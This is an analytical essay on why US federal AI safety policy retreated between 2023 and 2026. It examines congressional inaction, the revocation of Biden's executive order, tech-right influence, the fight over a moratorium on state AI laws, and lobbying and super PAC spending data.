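The number of AI bills depends on which bills are included. Salon (2023) reported that members of the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, had introduced nearly 70 bills touching on AI by June 2023. The Wilder School at Virginia Commonwealth University, citing the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, puts the total for the two years at over 150 and says that none became law. The Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* includes bills that would restrict high-risk AI, require evaluations or transparency, put a regulator in charge, create liability or order a study to inform regulation, along with some data protection bills.

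Congress passed some laws that mentioned AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) cites a 2024 aviation law with a provision on AI for airport safety, and another law about equipment for detecting fentanyl. Neither imposed duties on frontier developers. Members had introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defence bills, and none gave any agency broad power to regulate AI.

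Most bills fail in any Congress, so the fact that none of the 150 passed is weaker evidence of hostility than it looks. The DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims of AI-generated sexual images sue, passed the Senate by unanimous consent, but Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that it was still waiting in the House that December. A contested bill on frontier AI had little chance if one that no senator objected to could stall.

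In *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding rules, describes the period as one of "unusual consensus that something must be done, and urgently". That may be accurate, but agreeing on what to do is much harder. The House task force led by Obernolte and Lieu made 89 recommendations in its December 2024 report and advised Congress to take an incremental approach.

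The frontier measures that did exist rested on weaker foundations than a statute.

| Measure | What it rested on | Who could end it without Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Company commitments of July 2023 and May 2024 | The companies' word | Each company, for itself |
| Reporting duty for frontier developers | Biden's executive order | Any later president |
| AI Safety Institute | A Commerce Department decision | A later president or Commerce Secretary |
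| Testing agreements of August 2024 | Voluntary agreement | The institute or the companies |
| Regular reporting rule, proposed in September 2024 | A proposal the department had not completed | The Commerce Department |

Biden's order required more than 50 federal agencies to take more than 100 specific actions, all of which depended on an order that a later president could revoke. The momentum of 2023 was therefore broad but had little legal protection. This is the strongest evidence for the shallow-momentum explanation because it doesn't require guessing how sincere the politicians were.

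### Leicht's three missing sources of strength

Leicht considers three things that could have made politicians defend safety policy once it became politically damaging: voters who treat it as a priority, a party that has made it part of its platform, or a deal with so little political downside that both parties could pass it quietly. He argues that safety policy had none of these by 2025.

Leicht's argument about voters starts from the gap between how many supported regulation and how much the issue mattered to them. Opponents of regulation could also connect their case to things people already cared about, such as economic growth, less bureaucracy and American supremacy. Leicht thinks safety advocates were partly responsible for their own weakness, because effective altruism had chosen to be an elite movement with little to offer the general public. Pew's 2026 figures suggest that their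 position has since improved, but they don't show how many of the voters concerned about AI are concerned about frontier models.

A party can protect a policy that most voters don't follow closely, because the party will eventually return to power and try again. But Democrats had not campaigned on their AI record in 2024, and Leicht saw little protest from them when Vance dismissed safety in Paris. Republicans still associated safety policy with Biden, so its connection to Democrats hurt it without giving it much protection. Leicht doubted that Democrats would make it a priority in 2026. By autumn 2026, 54% of Democratic voters called AI very important to their vote, against 34% of Republican voters. Democratic candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio made data centres central to their campaigns, but that was a different issue from the safety policy Leicht had in mind.

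Leicht uses the term "Secret Congress" for the low-profile bargaining through which both parties pass measures that few voters notice. It works only for measures that impose little burden, because otherwise one side can gain by making a public fight of them. Licences or a slower pace of development would cost companies money and expose politicians to the charge of losing to China. Leicht's argument explains why measures like these failed. But Congress also let the bill to put the AI Safety Institute into law lapse, though the bill would have imposed a fairly small burden, and Congress's crowded calendar explains that at least as well.

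### Does the issue-attention cycle fit?

The economist Anthony Downs offered a general account of how public concern rises and fades in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He called it the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. A problem exists, and some experts or interest groups worry about it, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people become confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
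3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, feel threatened by the costs or get bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals. Institutions created during the enthusiasm often survive.

Much of this resembles what happened with AI. Researchers had worried about advanced AI for years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and alarmed a wider audience. In 2023 Schumer promised quick action. By 2024 legislators were hearing that strict rules would sacrifice innovation and help China, and their interest cooled. In October 2023 Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who thought existential risk was getting too much attention, had already told Politico that many felt "we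 get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention".

But Downs was describing public interest, and the public's wish for caution seems to have lasted into 2025. Politicians also kept talking about AI, though now as a race to win. The cycle predicts neglect, so it fits Congress in 2024 reasonably well, when bills waited in committee, but explains little of what the executive branch did in 2025, when the president revoked an order on his first day in office. And since Downs did not say how long each stage should last, almost any issue that rises and falls can be made to fit.

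### The case against "there was little to lose"

Technical regulation often begins with a small group of specialists, so the closed forums and expert briefings of 2023 were not in themselves a sign of failure. Few voters have ever demanded a particular rule about bank capital. Central bankers negotiated the international standards in Basel, and the rules lasted because national regulators made them binding before attention moved on. Public alarm can also rescue a proposal that experts have already prepared. A bill to tighten American drug regulation was struggling in Congress until the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, and Congress passed the law in 1962. Elite support for frontier AI rules could have been enough if it had produced a statute, or if a crisis had arrived while a bill was ready.

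Some of what the elites built has also lasted despite weak public support. The AI Safety Institute had no statute and hardly any public following, yet it survived, under a new name, in an administration that had campaigned against Biden's AI policy. Perhaps officials found its testing useful, or perhaps closing it would have gained them little.

Shallow support also can't explain the timing. Biden's order was as easy to revoke in November 2023 as in January 2025, and voters gave AI safety little priority throughout. Shallow support explains why the order could be revoked, but not why Trump chose to revoke it on the day he took office, 20 January 2025, or why he chose to end the reporting duty while his Commerce Secretary chose to keep the institute.

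## Party platforms, orders and appointments: the election and the tech right

At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, more than a year before he revoked Biden's order, Trump promised to cancel it on his first day back in office. Biden had signed it about a month earlier, and the best-known technology investors did not endorse Trump until the following July.

The 2024 election could explain the retreat in two ways. The change of party may have been enough, in which case almost any Republican president would have withdrawn Biden's measures. Or the tech right may have been responsible, in which case a Republican who owed nothing to Andreessen or Sacks would have kept more of them. The early pledge favours the first explanation, at least for the revocation.

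### The pledge and the platform

Trump presented his pledge as a defence of free speech. At the same rally he claimed that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, had used AI to censor political speech, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. In a single sentence, he promised to cancel the order and ban such censorship, without mentioning startups or the reporting duty for frontier developers.

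By the following summer, Republicans had added an economic objection. The party's platform committee approved a platform on 8 July 2024, and the convention adopted it a week later. Its two sentences on AI called Biden's order "dangerous" because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The platform also promised to cut regulation across the whole economy, so Republicans had little need for the investors to suggest the point about innovation. The investors may still have done so, since Sacks had recently hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his home.

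Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the platform an "unsurprising response" to a president who had claimed so much authority over AI without Congress. In R Street's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he also blamed the order for derailing bipartisan work on legislation. The dates don't support that claim well, because the Senate's forums continued after Biden signed the order and a Senate committee approved the AI Safety Institute bill nine months later. But Thierer's reaction shows that a conservative could object to the order for reasons unrelated to venture capital.

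Some of Trump's allies were already preparing a replacement. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) describes a draft order that would fund military AI and start an immediate review of "burdensome regulations". Employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, had worked on it. The institute said the draft was not its official position, and the Trump campaign would not confirm any policy it had not announced itself.

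The draft would have kept testing and created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. The Trump administration instead left testing with the Commerce Department, where Biden had put it. According to the Post, the plan would favour Silicon Valley investors and defence contractors such as Palantir and Anduril, but the people the newspaper identified as working on the draft came from a conservative policy group.

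### What Andreessen and Horowitz wanted

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms. On 16 July 2024, eight days after the Republican platform committee approved the party's platform, they explained in a podcast episode, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), why they were backing Trump. They compared the candidates by what each one's policies would mean for startups, which they call "Little Tech".

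AI was one of three main reasons Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump. Another was Biden's proposal to tax unrealised capital gains, meaning increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that this was Andreessen's "final straw". Founders with valuable shares but little cash might have had to sell part of their companies to pay the tax. The third reason was Biden's treatment of cryptocurrency, which Axios thought the two men took most personally (*Crypto VCs split on the election*, 2024).

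On AI, the investors said Biden's order would regulate who could operate the largest computers and hand the industry to a few big companies, which Andreessen called an "OPEC of AI". This exaggerated what the order did. Owners of very large clusters had to report them but did not need a licence, and no model released by then was known to have crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. The investors may have been more worried about what would come next. A year later, the Trump administration objected on similar grounds, saying the order had "foreshadowed" an onerous regime. The investors also said White House officials had told them the government could classify whole areas of mathematics, as it had once done with nuclear physics, but this claim depends on their own account of a private conversation.

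Horowitz, who had endorsed Trump, told his staff in October 2024 that he and his wife would make a "significant" donation to Kamala Harris's campaign because she was a friend (Fortune, 2024). He emphasised that the gift was personal, so it doesn't show that he preferred her AI policy. But the gift makes it harder to treat his endorsement of Trump as a bargain in which Silicon Valley gave Trump its full support in return for control of AI policy.

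The endorsements came too late to have caused the December pledge. The investors could still have influenced it through private contacts in 2023, though there is no public evidence that they did. They had more opportunity to influence what Trump did after the revocation, because he gave one of them a job.

### Sacks in the White House

On 5 December 2024 Trump named David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, his "AI and crypto czar". Sacks was also a host of *All-In*, a podcast on which Trump had appeared that June. A photograph published with *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (Shivaram, 2025) shows Sacks beside Trump in the Oval Office on 23 January 2025 as Trump signed a series of executive orders. Sacks kept the post until 2026.

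One of those orders, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), assigned Trump's science adviser, his national security adviser and Sacks, as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, to review everything done under Biden's order and to write the action plan. Fortune (2025) noted that Trump named no existing policy that was holding AI back, so the reviewers had considerable freedom to decide what counted as an obstacle.

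Like Sacks, the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had links to the industry. He had worked for the investor Peter Thiel and later for the AI company Scale. But he had also served in Trump's first administration, so an ordinary Republican administration could well have appointed him without the alliance of 2024. It is harder to imagine one creating a single White House post for AI and crypto, the two industries that Andreessen and Horowitz had complained about on the same podcast.

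In January 2025 the new administration kept a last-minute order by Biden that set aside federal land for AI data centres, as Shivaram reports. Trump revoked it only on 23 July, when he issued his own order on data centres, according to CounselStack, a legal database. If he had been acting only out of hostility to Biden, he would have revoked it in January too. The administration seems to have distinguished between measures that helped companies build and measures that imposed duties on them, as both the tech right and ordinary pro-business Republicans would have done.

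### Vance in Paris

The investors' language appears most clearly in Vice President Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and promised "big tech, little tech" and all other developers a level playing field. Andreessen and Horowitz had made the same argument, and "little tech" was their name for startups.

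The shared phrase suggests a connection but doesn't prove that the investors shaped the policy. Vance had been a venture capitalist, and Fortune (2024) wrote during the campaign that his ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit AI regulation influenced his views. He may simply have agreed with them. Emails or drafts showing that the passage came from Sacks or Andreessen's firm would be much better evidence.

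The speech also appealed to other parts of Trump's coalition. Vance said American AI must remain free of "ideological bias" and would not become a tool for censorship, which was similar to Trump's complaint in Iowa. He promised a "pro-worker growth path" and insisted that AI would never replace human beings. His best-known remark on safety, that "hand-wringing" about it would not win the future of AI, appears in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. Vance pointed out that safety had been in the title of the conference "a couple of years ago". The French hosts had replaced it with "action" before he spoke, so he was not the first to shift the focus away from safety.

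### What the Action Plan kept

On 23 July 2025, the White House published the plan that Trump had requested, signed by Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as a race for "global dominance" and promises to remove "red tape". It also proposes deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guide to AI risk.

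But America's AI Action Plan also warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new national security risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, was to evaluate frontier models for these risks "in partnership with" their developers. The plan also called for research into interpretability, which tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs, and into ways of controlling AI systems. LawAI, a research institute for AI law, welcomed these parts and thought that protection against weapons risks should have support from both parties.

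On biology, the plan went further than voluntary testing. Institutions that received federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screened both orders and customers. The plan called for enforcing this requirement instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. Biden's order had also tied screening to research funding.

The plan didn't restore the requirement that frontier developers report their training runs and test results. Sacks and his colleagues accepted voluntary testing and conditions on laboratories' funding, but not a general legal duty on AI companies. Their opposition was therefore narrower than Vance's speech suggested. Anyone who blames the tech right for the retreat has to explain why its representative in the White House signed a plan that gave the former AI Safety Institute more work.

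### The moratorium

State AI laws seriously divided Trump's coalition in 2025, while frontier testing did not. In May, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws into the party's large budget bill. The White House supported the moratorium, and Sacks defended it publicly. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it for the Senate. Under the special rules for budget bills, Republicans needed no Democratic votes, but with 53 seats they could lose only three of their own.

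| Version | Who wrote it | What it would do to states | Main exemptions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Republicans on the Energy and Commerce Committee | Stop them enforcing AI laws for ten years | Laws that made AI easier to deploy; general laws that treated AI like other technology | The House passed the budget bill, 215 to 214 |
| Senate version, June 2025 | Ted Cruz | Apply the ten-year moratorium to states that took money from a new $500 million fund | Similar to the House bill | Several Republicans objected |
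| Compromise, 29 June 2025 | Cruz and Marsha Blackburn | Shorten the moratorium to five years | Laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, if they did not burden AI unduly | Blackburn withdrew the next day |
| Executive order, December 2025 | The White House | Sue them and withhold some federal money | None from lawsuits; child safety and some other subjects from a proposed federal law | Trump signed it without a vote in Congress |

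The House passed the budget bill narrowly, but the vote hid some opposition to the moratorium in it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and then said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Her vote alone could have defeated the bill. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the provision.

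Senator Marsha Blackburn objected partly because her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry and had passed a law in 2024 to stop people from using AI to imitate artists' voices. She also wanted federal rules to protect children online. Her compromise with Cruz exempted state laws on both subjects, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Companies could have used that condition to challenge the laws she wanted to save. After a day of criticism, Blackburn withdrew her support, saying that the provision could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives".

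Blackburn then joined Democrats in moving to delete the moratorium. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The vote shows that the tech right could not get a broad moratorium through a Republican Senate, but the margin is a poor measure of how many senators wanted states to regulate frontier AI. Cruz voted to delete his own provision because he could not win without Blackburn, and his allies had nothing to gain by recording a vote for it. The senators who had objected to the moratorium earlier had mostly talked about children, artists and states' rights.

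Three weeks later, the Action Plan took a softer line. It proposed limiting federal AI funding for states with "burdensome" rules, but said that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws".

### The order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn to add it to the annual defence bill, but failed. Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. giga.law's *Trump Administration Drafting Executive Order to Limit State AI Laws* (2025) warned that the order might exceed the president's powers. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, but he can ask courts to strike it down, tell agencies to adopt rules that override it, or attach conditions to federal money where Congress allows that.

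The order Trump signed on 11 December used all three methods. As published in the Federal Register, it gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws it identified could lose part of their federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider similar conditions for other grants. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national AI model reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws.

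The order gave Sacks, through his government post, a role in all the work it assigned. The task force, the Commerce Department and both commissions had to consult him, and he and Kratsios were to draft a federal law for Congress. This is better evidence of the tech right's influence than anything about the January 2025 revocation, because the campaign had not promised to override state AI laws and a large part of the Republican Party opposed doing so.

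Trump also made concessions to the people who had beaten the moratorium. He wrote that a national framework should protect children, respect copyrights and prevent censorship, which matches Blackburn's "kids, creators, and conservatives" almost exactly. The federal law proposed to Congress could not override state child-safety laws, but Trump placed no such limit on the task force's lawsuits.

He singled out only one state law, Colorado's on discrimination by algorithms, which he said might force models to produce false results. So the complaint about political bias in AI, central to his Iowa pledge before the investors joined him, was still prominent two years later.

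### Accelerationists and populists

The argument over state laws exposed a split in Trump's coalition. Accelerationists such as Andreessen and Sacks wanted companies to build quickly, with at most one light set of federal rules. Populists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, distrusted the technology companies and feared that AI would take workers' jobs and concentrate power in a few firms. Bannon campaigned against the moratorium, and in October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it.

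Some Republicans in office held similar views. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri proposed licences for advanced AI in 2023 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and in September 2025 they introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems to federal evaluation. The Daily Herald reported that Greene and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, defended the states' right to set their own AI policies while the White House was preparing its order against state laws.

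DeSantis is a useful example for the second claim about the election, because he ran against Trump for the Republican nomination. If he had become president without the support of Andreessen or Sacks, he would probably still have revoked Biden's order, since many conservatives shared the objections about free speech and executive power. But he might well have left state AI laws alone. His position in 2025 is imperfect evidence of this, because governors have an interest in defending state powers, and he might not have defended them as president.

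The America First Policy Institute, whose employees had worked on the 2024 draft order, later complained in its *America First AI Agenda* that America had no comprehensive framework for governing AI. This is only weak further evidence that some Trump loyalists wanted more than deregulation, because a framework could include safety duties or simply replace state laws with weaker federal ones.

The populists limited the tech right's influence but didn't defend Biden's policies. Bannon and Blackburn fought for state laws, child safety and artists, but neither led a campaign to restore the federal reporting duty. The tech right's investors therefore met little resistance from other Republicans when Trump revoked Biden's order, which he could do without Congress. They met much more when they needed senators to override their own states' laws. The tech right largely set White House AI policy in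 2025, but it didn't set the party's policy in Congress.

### If Harris had won

If Harris had won, Biden's executive measures would almost certainly have survived January 2025. As vice president, she had announced the AI Safety Institute while in Britain for the Bletchley summit. She had no reason to revoke an order from her own administration, and her officials could have completed the Commerce Department's reporting rule. But the rule would still have been vulnerable, because the part of the Defense Production Act it relied on was due to expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. Opponents could have demanded changes to the reporting duty in return for renewal.

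If Harris had narrowly won, Congress would probably have looked much the same. In 2024 Democrats were defending Senate seats in West Virginia, Montana and Ohio, which Trump would have carried anyway, and losing any two would have given Republicans the majority. Harris would then have needed Republican senators to pass binding frontier rules. Some, like Hawley, might have supported them, but legislators in both parties had become less supportive of strict rules before the election.

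Official language would have changed less, and differently, under a Democratic administration. The Democratic platform called for regulation to close the gap between innovation and the "rules of the road", according to GZERO Media. At her party's convention, Harris also promised that "America, not China" would win the competition for the 21st century. Her promise and Biden's data-centre order suggest that a Democratic administration would also have talked more about competition, but it probably wouldn't have told other governments that safety was a subject of the past.

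The attempt to stop states from legislating depended most on Trump's victory. Republicans could put the moratorium in a budget bill because they controlled both chambers and had a president ready to sign it. The December 2025 order needed only the president. If Harris had won, companies would still have asked her and Congress for relief from state laws, but they would have needed Democratic votes to get it, and Democrats could have demanded federal safety rules in return.

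## Lobbying and campaign spending records

Companies have to disclose some of their lobbying spending. Their filings are the main public data for testing the theory that AI companies praised rules in 2023 and then paid to defeat them. The number of clients lobbying on AI more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, but it is much harder to tell what the lobbying achieved.

### What a lobbying report contains

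Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, firms that lobby for clients and organisations with lobbyists on staff must file a report every quarter. It names the client, the lobbyists, and the chambers of Congress or agencies they contacted. The filer picks a broad issue area, such as taxes or defence, from a fixed list and describes the specific issues in a free-text box. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, explains that filers who lobbied on AI reported that in the free-text box.

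Anyone filing a lobbying report does not have to state which side the client took. A company that supported licensing requirements for frontier models and one that opposed them could both write "issues related to artificial intelligence". The filer also doesn't have to divide the money by issue. If a hospital chain paid a firm $100,000 in one quarter to lobby on Medicare, taxes and AI, the report would show only the total and the three issues. Outsiders could not tell whether AI took up half the work or a single phone call.

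Some paid influence does not appear in these records. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, an AI defence company that works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on its AI messaging. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so neither has to disclose the fees.

### Counting AI lobbyists

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counts organisations that report lobbying on AI. Public Citizen counts clients, individual lobbyists, and pairs of lobbyist and client, where one lobbyist working for five clients counts as five pairs.

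| What the researchers counted | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations (OpenSecrets) | 158 | 451 | 648 | |
| Clients (Public Citizen) | 304 | 594 | 821 | 1,024 |
| Individual lobbyists (Public Citizen) | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 |
| Lobbyist–client pairs (Public Citizen) | 1,672 | 3,555 | 4,792 | 6,110 |

AI lobbying therefore grew in 2023 by 185%, 95%, 66% or 113%, depending on the row. Public Citizen's figures also include lobbying on self-driving vehicles and data centres, although 90% of the lobbyists it counted in 2025 mentioned AI itself. More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on these issues at least once that year, but this figure doesn't measure how much of their time they spent on them.

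OpenSecrets later put its 2023 figure at 458, probably because of late or amended filings. The 2024 figure, 648, was 141% of that, an increase of about 41%. In January 2025, TechCrunch reported it as a 141% increase, which would mean that AI lobbying had more than doubled in the year before Trump returned.

Spending totals are a less reliable measure of AI lobbying than counts of lobbyists. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis 2024), an earlier Public Citizen report, cites OpenSecrets' finding that groups lobbying on AI spent $957 million in 2023. That figure covers their lobbying on every issue, so it would include a hospital chain's work on Medicare. Bloomberg Government estimated almost $130 million for 2025 by adding up what lobbying firms earned from clients whose filings mentioned AI or related terms, including "big data" and "smart glasses".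 This total can include fees for work on other issues, and it leaves out spending on companies' own lobbyists.

Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyist–client pairs in 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. But some companies and trade groups lobbied for stricter rules. The record industry's trade group, for example, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, partly to defend copyright against AI developers.

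Spending by groups worried about frontier risk is hard to find in these totals. The other 18% of pairs includes unions, universities and advocacy organisations. In 2023, 63 advocacy and research organisations hired 425 AI lobbyists, while technology companies hired 699, but many of those organisations may have been working on privacy or jobs. Anthropic, an AI developer that favours stricter oversight, had one of the biggest increases in lobbying spending in 2025, so even a total for AI companies would combine spending for and against stricter oversight.

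### Does lobbying cause the retreat, or does regulation cause the lobbying?

AI lobbying was flat from 2020 to 2022. The number of clients then grew by 95% in 2023, 38% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. Growth was fastest in 2023, when the White House was making frontier policy and senators were promising a law, well before the executive branch withdrew anything.

In a report for Public Citizen, Cheng and Tanglis found that the number of AI lobbyists contacting the White House rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the last. This is what we would expect if the threat of regulation brought lobbyists to Washington. They attributed the wider rise in AI lobbying to the technology's rapid development and to Biden's executive order. Two years later, in another Public Citizen report, Tanglis and O'Grady wrote that the surge in lobbyists had "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI".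 Regulation can be a cause of lobbying and lobbying can be the reason regulation failed, but the counts cannot establish that lobbying had this effect.

An increase in lobbying before a bill fails does not show that lobbying caused the failure. A software company that no bill affects may have no lobbyists, then hire three when a senator proposes licences for its products. If the bill dies in committee, the public record looks the same whether the lobbyists stopped it or the committee never had time for it. Even AI bills that companies had little reason to oppose failed in 2023 and 2024. Congress also passed no binding rules for frontier AI between 2020 and 2022, when there were far fewer AI lobbyists.

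Researchers therefore need evidence about particular decisions. Politico's account of IBM and Meta's campaign in May 2024 provides some evidence about Congress, because it identifies the companies, their arguments and the legislators who heard them. The most detailed case from the executive branch concerns a rule that never took effect.

### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

On 11 September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed making frontier developers' reports a quarterly obligation. The rule would have used the main compute threshold from Biden's order and covered companies' plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Companies would also have had to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau said the information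 would help it ensure that AI systems were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and had limited risk of misuse.

The department formally withdrew the proposal in December 2025. In September 2026, Freddy Brewster of The Lever, an investigative news outlet, discussed the withdrawal alongside donations from AI executives and investors to MAGA Inc., a super PAC supporting Trump. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

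Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) and The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions* summarise the investigation. The timeline below combines their accounts with Trump's earlier promises.

| Date | Decision or promise | Donation to MAGA Inc. |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Trump promises to cancel Biden's order | |
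| July 2024 | Republican platform repeats the promise | |
| September 2024 | Commerce Department proposes the rule | |
| January 2025 | | $5 million from Tools for Humanity, a company linked to Sam Altman |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | |
| February 2025 | | $1 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz |
| March 2025 | | $9 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, or $5 million in The New Republic's account |
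| June 2025 | | $5 million from Elon Musk |
| September 2025 | | $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna |
| December 2025 | Commerce Department withdraws the rule | |

The four sums Raw Story lists total $44 million, slightly less than its headline figure. The Brockmans' gift came less than three months before the withdrawal, and The Lever sums up the pattern as "money in, regulations out". The Lever also reports that AI companies campaigned against the rule, and The New Republic names OpenAI among the objectors.

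Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order 13 months before the first gift on the list, which makes the timing of the gifts much less damning. The Commerce Department had issued its proposal "principally pursuant to" that order and the Defense Production Act, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the proposal lost much of its legal basis and all of its presidential support. Of the $44 million, $39 million arrived after that. The administration had shown no sign of completing the proposal by the time it was withdrawn in December.

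The other measures Trump revoked are further evidence that he probably would have revoked the AI order without any gifts from AI donors. He revoked it in a batch of Biden-era measures, most of them unrelated to AI and of no interest to those donors, as part of a broader effort to undo his predecessor's work.

Donations could still have mattered despite the dates. A donor can reward a decision after it is made, and a president who expects rewards has a reason to act first. Revoking the order also didn't require the department to abandon reporting altogether. Officials could have tried to base a narrower rule on the Defense Production Act alone, and the donations may have helped discourage them. Emails from autumn 2025 showing that officials planned such a rule and dropped it after a donor complained would be strong evidence, but the published summaries of The Lever's investigation don't mention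 any.

The Brockmans' $25 million could more plausibly have influenced Trump's order that December against state AI laws than the decision on the reporting rule, which a campaign promise had already settled. This comparison doesn't show that the gift influenced either one.

Companies can also gain influence through appointments. In another Public Citizen report, *Corporate Capture at Commerce*, Everson and Pasternak (2026) examined 112 financial disclosures and found apparent conflicts of interest among more than one in four of Trump's senior appointees to the Commerce Department. The department has 13 bureaus, with duties from the oceans to the census, so this figure doesn't show who handled the AI rule or why they dropped it.

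Trump sometimes intervened against AI companies despite the donations. By June 2026, companies feared that lobbying too hard would bring export controls or other retaliation, according to The Next Web (2026), summarising a Politico report. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser under Biden, said that Trump's interventions amounted to "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" and were more damaging to companies than anything Biden had planned. Khan has a reason to defend Biden's record, but the companies' fear suggests that they had not bought control of federal policy.

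### The super PACs of 2026

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and other investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wanted light federal regulation of AI in place of differing state laws. Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The network has one arm for Democrats, one for Republicans, and a nonprofit that can run advertisements about AI policy without naming its donors.

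Supporters of stricter rules built a rival network, Public First. Its Public First Action committee raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). By comparison, Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for its first congressional fellows. By 2026, the safety side had enough money to compete with its opponents in individual races.

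| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published the week of the election. Leading the Future had the higher success rate mainly because it gave so much support to candidates in safe seats. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Both networks spent mostly on primaries, and only 5% of their combined direct spending went to contested general-election races.

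Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost his congressional primary in June, although Public First spent almost twice as much to elect him as Leading the Future spent to stop him. He blamed AI "oligarchs", and his defeat became the best-known example of the industry's power. Many factors can decide a single primary, but this result is poor evidence that the side with more money wins.

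The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. After the race, OpenAI employees protested and Brockman abandoned a plan to give the network another $25 million. In October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

Winning candidates did not always adopt their political backers' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the candidates the network supported most, called for "federal guardrails".

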